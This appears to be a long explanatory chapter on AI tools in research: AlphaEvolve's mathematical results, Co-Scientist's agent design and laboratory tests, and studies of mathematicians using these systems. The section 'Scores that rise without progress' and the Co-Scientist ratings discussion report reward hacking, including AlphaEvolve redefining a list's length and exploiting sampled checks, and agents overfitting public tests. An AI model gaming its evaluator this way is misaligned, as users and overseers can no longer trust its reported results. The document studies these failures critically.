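They prove with a few lines of algebra that such a list always gives a valid arrangement. The same result follows from the geometry of triangles. Any two points on the list form a triangle with the origin, and the side between the two points is at least as long as the other two sides. The longest side of a triangle lies opposite its largest angle, which is always at least 60 degrees, so the two points are at least 60 degrees apart as seen from the origin. Each point can then slide directly toward or away from the origin, without changing any angle, until a sphere centered on it just touches the central one.

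A reader can do this check by hand in three dimensions. There are 12 points with one coordinate equal to 0 and the other two equal to 1 or −1, such as (1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1). Each lies √2 from the origin, and the closest pairs, such as (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), are also √2 apart. The list passes, and an evaluator that counts points would give it a score of 12, which is Newton's answer. Adding (1, 1, 1) as a thirteenth point makes the list fail, because that point lies √3 from the origin but only 1 from (1, 1, 0).

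The evaluator does the same thing in 11 dimensions, with far more points. A list of 593 points has 175,528 pairs, too many to check by hand but easy for a computer.

If the score is the number of points, it jumps from 592 to 593 with nothing in between, so a list of 593 points with one tiny overlap earns no more than a hopeless one. A user could instead fix the number of points and score each list by the smallest distance between points divided by the greatest distance from the origin. A ratio of 1 is then a success and 0.98 is a near miss, so the system can measure its progress. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, found that AlphaEvolve does best when a problem has a smooth score that it can improve gradually, and that it sometimes struggles otherwise. Choosing such a score takes some understanding of the problem, even if the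 code is only a few lines long.

AlphaEvolve usually evolves programs that search for the points, rather than writing down the points directly. Georgiev and colleagues call this search mode. Each program starts from the best arrangement so far and runs for a fixed time, such as 100 or 1,000 seconds, and its score is the quality of the best arrangement it finds. One call to a language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates. Programs that make large improvements tend to do well early in a run, and those that make fine adjustments later.

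The published result was 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. All the coordinates are whole numbers, so the squared distances are too, and anyone can check the arrangement without rounding errors. The arrangement proves that the kissing number in dimension 11 is at least 593, but it does not rule out 594, and AlphaEvolve gave no method for improving upper bounds.

The mathematician Mikhail Ganzhinov set the earlier record of 592 by limiting his search to highly symmetrical arrangements. According to the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*, he considered the bound in dimension 11 weak and believed it could go well beyond 600.

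He was right that it could pass 600. In April 2026 AI agents reached 604 on a platform where they compete and share partial solutions, according to Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026). Together AI, the company behind the platform, had posted the problem and the code that checks solutions. On April 8 one agent submitted a promising arrangement, but some of its spheres overlapped very slightly. Ordinary computer arithmetic was not precise enough for the check, so the company's staff had to improve the code overnight. Over the following days several agents reduced the overlaps and then turned the coordinates into exact whole numbers.

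The agents beat AlphaEvolve's record by 11 spheres without being told how to arrange them. But people chose the problem and wrote the check, and they had to repair it when it was no longer adequate for the search. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* reported new lower bounds in nineteen dimensions in September 2026, so the record may have risen again.

### What AlphaEvolve has found

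Besides the kissing number, Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems and on several practical ones inside Google. The table gives some of the main results outside geometry.

| Task | What people chose to measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers | Number of multiplications | 48, down from 49 |
| Assign jobs to machines in Google's data centers | Performance in a simulator based on past workloads | Recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing capacity across all the machines |
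| Divide up large matrix multiplications when training Gemini | Running time on Google's chips | 23% faster, which cut training time by 1% |
| Run the attention step in a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models | Running time | 32% faster |

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. Saving one more matters because the method also applies to larger matrices, by treating them as 4×4 grids of smaller blocks and repeating. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, six levels of this would require about 12 percent fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. Earlier algorithms also used fewer than 49 multiplications, as Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, but nobody could apply them repeatedly to larger matrices.

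Researchers gave AlphaEvolve a standard matrix multiplication algorithm to start from and scored each new version on the fewest multiplications it achieved and how often it achieved that number. They also made the evaluator round every entry to a whole or half number, so that a solution had to be exact. Across 54 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve beat the best known result in 14, matched it in 38 and fell short in two. For some sizes, the researchers got better results by adding their own ideas to the initial program.

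AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75 percent of the mathematical problems and beat it on about 20 percent. These rates can't be assumed to hold for open problems in general, because the team selected problems that a computer could score. Two outside mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, suggested the problems that led to most of the discoveries and advised on how to express the problems for AlphaEvolve. Some gains were tiny, such as lowering the upper bound in a problem of Paul Erdős's from 0.380927 to 0.380924.

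Gómez-Serrano and Tao then worked with Google DeepMind researchers on the follow-up by Georgiev and colleagues, which covers 67 problems. AlphaEvolve again rediscovered the best known answer to most of them and improved on several. Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average, and on one easy problem, beating the published record took a few dollars of language model use. Much depended there on choosing the problem and the check well, and Georgiev and colleagues call the choice of checking code critical to the quality of the results. In harder cases, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scores led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

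People also did most of the interpreting. Tao wrote two new papers, each inspired by a different AlphaEvolve construction. But other AI systems did part of this work on another problem, the finite field Kakeya problem. AlphaEvolve found a general construction, Google's Deep Think model proved it correct, and AlphaProof turned the proof into a form that a computer could check line by line. People chose the problem and passed the results between the systems, but the mathematics itself was largely automatic.

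Outsiders can verify the mathematical results because Google DeepMind has published them with code to check them. The data center and training figures are the company's measurements of its own systems. They are still fairly convincing, since Google tested the scheduling program on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not used, then saw the same benefit after deploying it. Engineers also checked the code before relying on it, and human experts confirmed that the faster attention code was correct for all possible inputs.

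Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve's main limitation is its need for an automated evaluator. They note that researchers can simulate or automate only some experiments in the natural sciences. AlphaEvolve can use language models to grade ideas instead, but its developers had not optimized it for this.

This limitation matters a great deal for medicine, because a clinical trial is the evaluator that would settle whether a drug helps patients. A run that scored just 1,000 candidates, each in a Phase 2 trial with 100 people, would need 100,000 patients. Successful start-ups typically took 1.7 years to get from the start of Phase 2 to the start of Phase 3, so ten rounds, each building on the one before, would take about 17 years. In practice researchers would have to use a quicker measure, such as how tightly a molecule binds to its target or what it does to cells in a dish. AlphaEvolve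 could then improve scores on that measure very effectively, but people would have to judge whether the measure has anything to do with patients getting better.

### The seven steps of research in both systems

The table applies the seven steps from question to interpretation to AlphaFold and AlphaEvolve as their developers designed them.

| Step | AlphaFold | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the question | Biologists posed the general problem, and a user chooses the protein | The user |
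| 2. Propose a hypothesis | AlphaFold proposes a shape, and people propose what the protein has to do with a disease | AlphaEvolve proposes programs, starting from one that the user supplies |
| 3. Define what counts as success | DeepMind's researchers, who trained it to match measured structures | The user, who writes the evaluator |
| 4. Search for candidates | AlphaFold | AlphaEvolve |
| 5. Select what to test | People, with the confidence score as a guide | AlphaEvolve during a run, and people when they choose which results to use |
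| 6. Run the test | Structural biologists in the laboratory | The evaluator, with further tests by engineers for practical uses |
| 7. Interpret the result | People | Mostly people, with some help from other AI systems in mathematics |

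## Co-Scientist: its design and the laboratory tests of its hypotheses

The kind of evaluator that AlphaEvolve needs can't reliably score a claim such as "blocking this enzyme will slow scarring in the liver". Scientists judge such claims by reading, arguing with colleagues and eventually running an experiment. Co-Scientist uses language models for the reading and arguing, and leaves the experiment to people. It returns a ranked list of hypotheses with the reasoning behind them and suggested tests.

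Google announced Co-Scientist in February 2025. In *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist*, Gottweis and Natarajan (2025) presented it as a virtual collaborator for researchers who need both deep knowledge of their own field and a broad view of others. Nature published the peer-reviewed paper, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Juraj Gottweis and colleagues), on May 19, 2026. According to Nature Asia's press release about the paper, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the system runs on Gemini 2.0 and its developers have so far tested it mainly in biomedicine. Gemini 2.0 was more than a year old when the paper appeared, so the same design might do better with a newer model.

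### From a research goal to a ranked list

In the liver disease test, scientists asked Co-Scientist for a novel hypothesis about specific epigenetic alterations that contribute to myofibroblast formation in liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver. Myofibroblasts are the cells that make the scar tissue, and epigenetic alterations change which genes a cell uses without changing its DNA sequence. A goal like this already contains a good deal of scientific judgment, because it settles the disease, the type of cell and the kind of cause to look for. The scientist can also add constraints, preferences or papers for Co-Scientist to read.

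Seven agents then share the work. Each is the Gemini model with its own instructions.

- The Supervisor breaks the goal into tasks, hands them to the other agents and decides where to spend computing time.
- The Generation agent searches the literature, picks out areas to focus on and writes the first hypotheses.
- The Reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. It checks whether a hypothesis is correct, testable and new, and can break it into its assumptions to check each one separately.
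- The Proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are and groups them, so that the list does not fill up with versions of one idea.
- The Ranking agent runs a tournament in which hypotheses compete in pairs.
- The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or extending the ones that rank highest.
- The Meta-review agent looks for patterns in the reviews and debates, such as a mistake that keeps recurring. It passes this feedback to the other agents and writes the final summary for the scientist.

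The agents repeat this work many times, often in parallel. Suppose the Generation agent proposes that a certain enzyme switches on the genes for scar tissue. The Reflection agent might object that the enzyme is scarce in liver cells. If the hypothesis still does well in the tournament, the Evolution agent can write a second version about a related enzyme. The new version competes against the old one instead of replacing it, so a change for the worse does little harm.

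AlphaEvolve gets its scores by running code, whereas Co-Scientist checks claims against scientific papers and data. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) reports that the system spends most of its computing time on this verification. Co-Scientist searches the web and specialist databases such as UniProt (proteins) and ChEMBL (compounds and their biological effects). In a few collaborations, the company is also testing it with AlphaFold as a tool. These checks can catch a hypothesis that contradicts a known result, but not a false one that agrees with everything published.

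While Co-Scientist runs, scientists can narrow the goal, review a hypothesis or enter one of their own, which then competes with the rest. These steps are optional, so a run can involve a person throughout or only at the beginning and end. Google DeepMind describes the system as a partner in research and makes users responsible for any decision they base on its output. The system's safety software is also meant to flag unethical research goals.

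### How the tournament works

The Ranking agent compares two hypotheses at a time. It stages a debate of several turns for leading hypotheses and makes a quicker comparison for weaker ones. Each result changes both hypotheses' Elo ratings, which are computed from wins and losses, as in chess. A new hypothesis starts at 1200.

The ratings give an expected score for each match, which is roughly the probability of winning:

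expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((rival's rating − own rating) / 400))

Suppose a new hypothesis rated 1200 is matched against one whose rating has risen to 1400. The difference of 200, divided by 400, is 0.5. Ten to the power of 0.5 is about 3.16, so the new hypothesis has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 3.16), or about 0.24, and should win about one match in four. The other hypothesis has an expected score of about 0.76.

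After the match, each rating changes by the difference between the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the expected score, multiplied by a constant. With a constant of 32, a common choice in chess, a win would raise the newcomer from 1200 to 1224 and lower the favorite from 1400 to 1376. If the newcomer lost, it would drop only 8 points, so an upset moves the ratings about three times as much as the expected result.

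A rating system can produce a usable order of a hundred hypotheses without comparing all 4,950 pairs.

In Co-Scientist's tournament, Gemini judges hypotheses that it wrote itself. A high rating therefore means that Gemini tends to pick that hypothesis over the others on the list, and gives no independent evidence that the hypothesis is true. If Gemini is wrong about a protein, it may write a hypothesis that depends on the mistake and then judge it the winner, unless the literature search turns up a correction.

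The ratings are also only relative, since adding 100 points to every one would leave all the expected scores unchanged. A rating of 1500 for one research goal can't be compared with a rating of 1500 for another, because hypotheses for different goals haven't been matched against each other.

### What the ratings measure

The developers used the ratings to find out whether Co-Scientist's ideas improve as it spends more time on them. For each of 203 research goals, they ordered the hypotheses by when the system produced them. Both the best rating and the average of the ten best rose over the course of a run.

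The result is good evidence that the tournament and the Evolution agent work as designed, since later hypotheses tend to beat earlier ones. It is much weaker evidence that the later hypotheses are better science. The ratings would also rise if the system were learning to write hypotheses that Gemini scores highly for their persuasiveness rather than their scientific merit, which would be a form of reward hacking.

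The developers tested the ratings on GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions with known answers. Answers with higher ratings were more likely to be correct, and the top-rated answer was correct for about 78 percent of the questions. The ratings therefore help identify correct answers to questions like these, but untested hypotheses are harder for the model to judge because it has less information to use.

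At the developers' request, seven biomedical experts wrote 15 research goals and gave their best guess at a solution to each. Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually earned higher ratings than the experts' guesses, but Gemini again did the rating, so the ratings can't show which were better.

For 11 of the 15 goals, experts ranked Co-Scientist's output against that of three general-purpose language models, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give an average of 2.5, so its lead was very small. The experts also scored its output 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact, both higher than the other models' scores. With only 11 goals, these results suggest at most a modest preference for Co-Scientist over an ordinary language model. The experts judged the proposals before anyone had tested them.

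### Leukemia drugs

The developers and their collaborators then tested some of the system's ideas in the laboratory. They began with drug repurposing, or finding a new use for an existing drug. This can save years because researchers usually already know how the drug behaves in people and what its side effects are.

People made the main choices. The researchers defined a search over 2,300 drugs and 34 types of cancer, or 78,200 possible pairs. They then focused on acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive cancer of the white blood cells, and showed oncologists 30 candidate drugs for it. The oncologists chose five to test, and three of these, including the melanoma drug binimetinib, were active against leukemia cells in the laboratory.

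Three of the five candidates tested succeeded, but with so few tests, the true success rate for candidates chosen this way could plausibly be anywhere between about 15 and 95 percent. Co-Scientist's contribution to these successes is also unclear. The oncologists presumably picked the candidates they found most convincing, and nobody tested the other 25. Many cancer drugs kill several kinds of cancer cells in a dish, so some candidates might have succeeded however they were chosen. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed to test some drugs that Co-Scientist ranked low and some that oncologists had picked without its help.

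In a second run, Co-Scientist proposed candidates without expert input. Experts still chose the three to test, and one of them, KIRA6, was active. It acted on one line of leukemia cells at 10 nanomolar and on the control line at 180 nanomolar. The 18-fold difference is encouraging, because a cancer drug has to harm cancer cells at a dose that healthy cells can survive. But a single control line poorly represents all the healthy tissues in the body. KIRA6 also lacks the main advantage of repurposing, because it is a research compound that no regulator has approved, and its developers would have to establish its safety in people from the beginning.

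The researchers also tested seven drug combinations for synergy, which means that two drugs together do more than their separate effects would predict. Five combinations were synergistic in one cell line and three in the other, so at most three were synergistic in both. That makes it hard to guess which would work in a third line, let alone in patients, whose leukemias differ from one another.

Outside scientists criticized the leukemia work after it was announced in 2025. The pathologist Favia Dubyk told TechCrunch that Google had given too little information to judge whether the tool could help, and Futurism reported that she thought no legitimate scientist would take such vague results seriously. The paper in Nature answers part of this objection by reporting concentrations, control cells and further tests. It doesn't settle whether the ideas were new. For a repurposed drug, a new idea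 may just mean that nobody has published on that drug and that disease together, which is a much lower standard than Hassabis's.

All of these tests were in vitro, and cells in a dish have no liver to break a drug down, no immune system and no heart to damage. According to Nature Asia, Gottweis and his colleagues say the treatments would need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment. They have no animal or patient results showing that any of these drugs or combinations would help. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, sensibly proposes that laboratory tests like these support a candidate under the conditions of the test, but do not make it a clinically validated therapy or establish how the disease works in general.

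FutureHouse, another developer of AI for science, published a paper in Nature on the same day about a similar system called Robin. Robin suggested a drug that nobody had proposed before for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Its developers also say the treatments it suggested still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

### Drugs against liver scarring

*AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports the liver test in detail. This test used a better laboratory model and included a small comparison with a human expert. The team includes Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford University, and several Google employees.

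Liver fibrosis contributes to about a million deaths a year, and many drugs that looked promising in the laboratory have failed in trials. Guan and colleagues mainly blame poor laboratory models. Earlier cell cultures lacked some of the cell types involved and did not form the thick collagen fibers of a real scar, and scarring may work differently in animals than in people.

The team therefore used organoids, tiny pieces of human liver tissue grown from stem cells. They had altered the stem cells so that any cell making a particular collagen would glow. They put 10,000 young liver cells in each small well. Three days later they added TGFβ, a signaling protein that causes scarring, and gave some of the organoids a drug at the same time. They then measured the glow under a microscope to estimate the amount of scarring. They also stained the cells to count them, so they could tell if a drug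 was reducing the scarring simply by poisoning the tissue.

Co-Scientist suggested three targets, all proteins that influence which genes a cell uses. For comparison, Peltz reviewed the literature and chose two targets of the same general kind. The table shows the results when the team tested drugs that block each target.

| Target | Who suggested it | Drugs tested | Result in organoids |
|---|---|---|---|
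| HDAC enzymes | Co-Scientist | Vorinostat | Blocked scarring without toxicity |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | JQ1, I-BET762 and ZEN-3694 | All three blocked scarring without toxicity |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | GSK3685032 | No reduction in scarring, and toxic to cells |
| EZH2 | Peltz | GSK126 | No reduction in scarring |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | PFI-3 | No reduction in scarring |

Two of Co-Scientist's three targets worked, and neither of Peltz's two did. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) emphasizes this contrast, but it rests on only five targets. If two of the five were certain to work and chance alone decided who picked them, Co-Scientist would have picked both 30% of the time. The comparison also included only one expert, and according to Google DeepMind, Peltz chose his targets because they were prominent in the fibrosis literature. Another specialist,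 or Peltz with more time, might have chosen differently.

People may also have influenced Co-Scientist's side of the comparison. Google DeepMind writes that Peltz asked the system for three candidates, but Gottweis and colleagues write that experts selected the three targets from those the system proposed. If the second account is right, Co-Scientist's two successes also depended on the experts' judgment, and the experiment compared an expert working alone with experts working from an AI's list. Scientists would probably use the system this way anyway, but such a comparison can't show how well Co-Scientist chooses by itself.

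No published test of Co-Scientist has properly compared it with experts working unaided. Such a test would give both the same goal and the same amount of time, include the same number of drugs from each, and keep the experimenters from knowing who had suggested which drug. It would also need far more than five targets.

Peltz chose EZH2 partly because drugs that block it had reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models. Its failure in the organoids means either that the mouse results do not carry over to human tissue or that the organoids miss a benefit that exists in a living body. The second explanation is quite possible, because organoids of this kind lack blood flow and most of the immune system, which may be involved in fibrosis. In that case, a drug that works in the organoids could also fail in people.

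The experiment also gives little information about reversing fibrosis, because the team added each drug together with the protein that causes scarring and so measured whether the drug prevents new scars. Most patients already have scars at diagnosis, and Google DeepMind writes that Peltz is looking for medicines that can slow, stop or reverse fibrosis.

Vorinostat, an approved cancer drug, was the most promising result. Organoids treated with it were among those most like healthy ones. Google DeepMind writes that it blocked 91 percent of a damage response that can drive liver scarring. Guan and colleagues specify that this figure refers to changes that TGFβ causes in the structure of chromatin, the packed form in which a cell stores its DNA. Blocking 91 percent of those changes does not necessarily prevent 91 percent of the scarring.

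Li calls this shift "claim drift", in which a claim grows stronger than the evidence supports. Guan and colleagues do some of this themselves when they conclude that they have identified a potential new generation of treatments. Patients might have to take a fibrosis drug for years, and side effects that are acceptable in cancer treatment may not be acceptable over that time.

Novelty is more disputed for liver fibrosis than for leukemia. The developers had described the three targets as novel. According to Futurism, Steven O'Reilly of the British biotechnology company Alcyomics told New Scientist that all the drugs Google had identified were already well established as antifibrotic and that there was nothing new in the work. In its 2026 account, Google DeepMind calls the find a needle in the haystack of the scientific literature but makes a weaker claim, that only a handful of papers had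 linked one of the two effective drugs to liver fibrosis.

O'Reilly is right that this description is hard to reconcile with a claim to novelty, because other scientists had already made the link. Still, the comparison with Peltz suggests that the system may be good at finding overlooked ideas among thousands of papers, which would help a laboratory that can test only a few ideas. Peltz chose targets that were prominent in the literature, while Co-Scientist found a neglected one that did better in the organoids.

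Co-Scientist also helped to plan the experiments. It suggested measuring gene activity in individual cells to see how fibrosis and the drugs change them, and the team did this with more than 600,000 cells. The method is widely used, so many specialists would have suggested it too, but the data help to interpret the results because they indicate how each drug works. Five kinds of drug reduced scarring, including three already known to be antifibrotic. Each affected the cells that produce scar tissue differently, but all five reduced the changes in chromatin. Guan and colleagues conclude that epigenetic changes play an important part in the disease. This supports the general idea in Co-Scientist's hypotheses, even though its specific suggestion about DNMT1 failed.

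### How bacteria pass on their genes

The third test needed no new experiment because the researchers already had the answer. Bacteria can pass genes to each other, including genes for antibiotic resistance. Some of these transfers depend on phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a shell that holds its DNA and often a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA.

José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his colleagues study pieces of bacterial DNA that build their own shells but have to use the tails of phages. They had found the same pieces in many species of bacteria, which was puzzling because a phage tail can usually attach to only a few species. Their experiments showed that the shells can join to tails from different phages, and that the tail determines which bacteria the DNA can enter.

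Before publishing this result, the researchers asked Co-Scientist why these pieces of DNA occur in so many species. After two days, its top-ranked hypothesis was that they interact with the tails of different phages and can therefore reach a wider range of hosts.

This is a good test of prediction because it was blind, like the CASP competition for protein structures. But CASP scores each team on many proteins, while Co-Scientist answered only one question here, so its success doesn't show how often it would be right on others.

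Comparing two days with the years that the researchers spent is also misleading, because much of their time went into the experiments that showed the hypothesis was correct. Without those experiments, it would have been one of several plausible ideas on a list. Still, a laboratory that had received the list first could have started with the right experiment, which might have saved a lot of time.

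New Scientist raised a more serious doubt about novelty. It reported that the system had been given a 2023 paper in which Penadés's group described how these pieces of DNA take tails from phages. The researchers thought at the time that the pieces could use only tails from phages infecting the same cell, but later discovered that the shells could also pick up tails outside it. On this account, Co-Scientist was given most of the answer and had only to add the last step, or perhaps just to leave out the same-cell restriction.

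Penadés largely accepted this. He told the magazine that everything had already been published in separate pieces and that the system had put them together. This is a reasonable defense of the tool, because combining known facts into the right explanation is a large part of a scientist's work. It is still a weaker claim than saying the system discovered a new mechanism from scratch, and the researchers had also supplied the question that its hypothesis answered.

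### The seven steps in the three tests

Co-Scientist does more than AlphaFold or AlphaEvolve to propose scientific hypotheses, but unlike AlphaEvolve, it cannot test what it proposes. Its developers hope to eventually connect it to automated laboratories.

| Step | Leukemia | Liver fibrosis | Bacterial gene transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the question | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers |
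| 2. Propose a hypothesis | Co-Scientist | Co-Scientist, with two rival targets from Peltz | Co-Scientist, with a similar answer already known to the researchers |
| 3. Define what counts as success | Researchers: activity against leukemia cells | Researchers: less scarring without toxicity | Researchers: a match with their unpublished result |
| 4. Search for candidates | Co-Scientist, among drugs and cancers that researchers specified | Co-Scientist | Co-Scientist |
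| 5. Select what to test | Oncologists chose five of 30, and experts chose three in the second run | Experts, according to Gottweis and colleagues | Co-Scientist ranked the matching hypothesis first |
| 6. Run the test | Laboratory scientists | Laboratory scientists | Laboratory scientists, before the system ran |
| 7. Interpret the result | Researchers | Researchers, with a method that Co-Scientist suggested | Researchers |

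Step 5 would matter less if testing were cheap. Google DeepMind writes that Co-Scientist can explore thousands of research directions, while the laboratories tested eight single drugs from its leukemia lists and drugs for three of its fibrosis targets. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question these systems raise for policymakers and research funders. As the lists grow longer, whoever chooses the few ideas to test will have more influence on what scientists find.

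## How researchers work with AlphaEvolve and AlphaFold in practice

AlphaEvolve can run for days without anyone approving its changes, and AlphaFold needs only a protein's sequence to predict its shape. But users of both systems work before, between and after runs, and a few studies have looked at what they do.

### Eleven mathematicians and 2,300 experiments

The most detailed study of AlphaEvolve's users is *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, in which Alex Bäuerle, Adam Connors and colleagues at Google DeepMind followed 11 mathematicians for three months. All were faculty members or senior researchers at universities in the United States and Europe. Some rarely wrote code, while others were proficient in Python. After a 45-minute introduction, they chose their own problems and were free to experiment as they liked. They created more than 2,300 experiments, an average of over 200 each.

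The team logged the settings and results of every experiment and collected the messages from a channel that participants shared with AlphaEvolve's designers. It also interviewed participants after three to four weeks. Two researchers separately sorted the interviews and messages into themes, then compared their results.

The team spent nine months building a new interface for AlphaEvolve before the study. Users describe a problem in a chat window, and an AI assistant drafts the problem statement, the starting program and the evaluator. Users can test this setup before starting a run that may take days and thousands of calls to a language model. Another AI program checks the setup for known loopholes.

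AlphaEvolve ran the inner loop by itself. In the outer loop, participants switched constantly between what the paper calls intentmaking and sensemaking. Intentmaking means finding out what to ask by trying things, and sensemaking means working out what the results show.

Google DeepMind was studying its own tool, and the lead researchers had helped to create the interface. Participants could ask the designers for help and had no strict limits on computing costs, unlike most academics. The study had no comparison group working without AlphaEvolve. It is therefore good evidence of the kinds of work people did, but weak evidence that the tool saved them time.

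### Finding out what to ask

One typical participant began with a series of short runs on a problem, changing the setup after each, before starting runs that lasted several days. This was partly because a sensible mathematical goal can be a poor guide for a search.

In one exchange, a participant wanted to slice every edge in a problem with as few hyperplanes (the higher-dimensional equivalent of flat planes) as possible. The search had stalled because the score only counted hyperplanes, so near misses got no credit, as with counting spheres in the kissing number problem. A member of the team suggested allowing incomplete solutions but penalizing every edge they missed.

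A made-up formula shows why the size of the penalty matters. Suppose the score is the number of hyperplanes plus a penalty times the share of edges missed, and lower is better. A complete solution with six hyperplanes scores 6. With a penalty of 10, five hyperplanes that miss 2 percent of the edges score 5.2, so the incomplete solution wins. Covering the missing edges with the same number of hyperplanes would improve its score by only 0.2. With a penalty of 100, the incomplete solution scores 7 and loses. AlphaEvolve can then lower the score gradually by missing fewer edges, down to 5 for a complete solution with five hyperplanes.

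The participant pointed out that one problem remains, since a solution covering 99 percent of the edges may look nothing like one that covers them all. No formula determines whether a near miss will lead to a full solution, so the mathematician has to know the problem well enough to guess.

Participants were also learning how AlphaEvolve behaves while using it to study something else. The assistant made this easier by writing the code, and one participant said that without the assistant they "would have never really gotten anywhere".

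The paper suggests that AI may speed up science in the near term mostly by making ideas easier to try, rather than by coming up with ideas that people could not. This is plausible for mathematics, where a computer can check many answers quickly. It is less likely in fields where each check takes months in a laboratory, and the team warns that its findings may not carry over to them.

### Scores that rise without progress

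Reward hacking was common. In one participant's run, AlphaEvolve created a new type of list and redefined its "length". The same trick would work on a careless evaluator for the kissing number. If the evaluator relied on the list's own definition of length, it could score 12 points as 1,000, though anyone who plotted the points would see only 12.

Participants mostly caught such problems by looking at what a program had built, often as a picture, and at the shape of the score chart. They seldom read the programs, which could run to more than 1,000 lines. Some added a second score as a cross-check, such as the best result with no rule violations. The automatic check caught many familiar tricks before a run began, but new ones kept appearing. One participant said often when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating".

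Georgiev and colleagues also saw AlphaEvolve exploit gaps in its tests. Some of their problems require a condition to hold everywhere, such as a function never falling below zero, but a computer can test only a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve sometimes proposed solutions that met the condition at those points but violated it between them.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) shows how a second test can catch this kind of error. The study recorded 121 runs of four publicly available systems that evolve programs as AlphaEvolve does. Some runs used old programming contest problems, which come with public tests for contestants and private tests that decide the final ranking.

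On one problem, a system called ShinkaEvolve raised its score on the public tests. When the researchers ran its successive top-scoring programs on the private tests, their rating fell by 1,610 points over the run, presumably because the programs had adapted to quirks of the public tests. OpenEvolve, another of the four systems, gained 1,606 points on the private tests for the same problem. Two of the four systems overfitted to the public tests on at least 30 percent of the problems.

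Even a genuine improvement can be hard to interpret. One of the mathematicians could not tell whether a result was "a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy". Pelleriti and colleagues found that the most common change in their runs was tuning numbers in an existing program, so a user who wants a new mathematical idea, and not just a better numerical result, still has to look for it.

### What expert knowledge adds

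Across 67 problems, Georgiev and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve always performed much better when the user was an expert on the problem, and that insightful advice in the prompt almost always led to significantly better results. These are the team's impressions, not the results of a controlled comparison.

One experiment, on Nikodym sets in a finite grid with q points on each side, isolates the effect of a hint. A set is Nikodym if every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to make the set as small as possible. For certain grids, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q^(3/2) of the q² points.

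Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out only about q log q points. The team then reran the experiment with one added hint, that a set of the smaller size was possible. AlphaEvolve immediately found much smaller sets and eventually matched the known result. For q = 10,201, the hint raised the number of points left out from roughly 94,000 to about a million, ignoring constant factors.

Nobody can give such a hint about an open problem, because nobody knows how good the best possible answer is. An expert can only make an educated guess.

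In the three-dimensional version of the problem, AlphaEvolve produced a promising set built from complicated surfaces, which Google's Deep Think model struggled to analyze. The team's mathematicians simplified the surfaces by hand, added ideas from probability and found a set that was better than both AlphaEvolve's and the previous best. For the related Kakeya problem in four and five dimensions, the mathematicians checked Deep Think's proofs by hand. At least in four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, which had verified a simpler case.

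The team concludes that AlphaEvolve excels at finding results that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had spent the time to find. It is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

### The AI co-mathematician

Google DeepMind has since built a system that automates more of the outer loop. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn et al., 2026) describes a group of Gemini agents that search the literature, write and run code, attempt proofs and review each other's work. By May 2026 the company had given a small number of mathematicians access.

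A project starts with a conversation between the user and the coordinator agent. In the paper's example, the user wants to prove upper limits on the size of a sofa that can get around corners in a corridor. The agent asks which version of the problem to work on, and whether the user wants to prove that a known limit is the best possible or would accept any new limit. It then drafts a research question and goals, which the user edits and approves before the main work begins.

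Several groups of agents then work in parallel. Each has to produce a report that all its AI reviewers accept. If it can't, the system marks the work as unfinished and tells the user. In the example, a computer search grew too large, so the coordinator asked the mathematician for a better way to narrow it down. Users can also step in at any time. The mathematician therefore chooses the problem, approves the goals, supplies ideas when the agents are stuck and judges the reports.

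The topologist Marc Lackenby used the system on a question from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems about groups. A group can be described by generators and relations, which are equations that the generators satisfy. The question was whether every finite group has a description in which removing any one relation would make the group infinite. The group with one generator a and the relation a² = 1 has two elements, and removing the relation makes it infinite, so this description qualifies. Adding the redundant relation a⁴ = 1 gives another description of the same group, but this one doesn't qualify because removing either relation leaves a finite group.

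The system set up one line of work to prove the claim and another to disprove it. Agents found two descriptions without the property, but correctly noted that this did not answer the question, because the same groups might have other descriptions that have it. An AI reviewer then noticed a way to prove that the answer is yes. A reviewer also found a flaw in the resulting proof, and the system marked the proof as incorrect.

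Lackenby read the rejected proof, which a user who trusted the "incorrect" label might have thrown away. He thought its strategy was very clever and realized he knew how to fill the gap. After he explained how, the system wrote a complete proof. He then made the result more general and added examples, and a final AI review found two minor mistakes. He concluded that the system works best for someone who knows the field.

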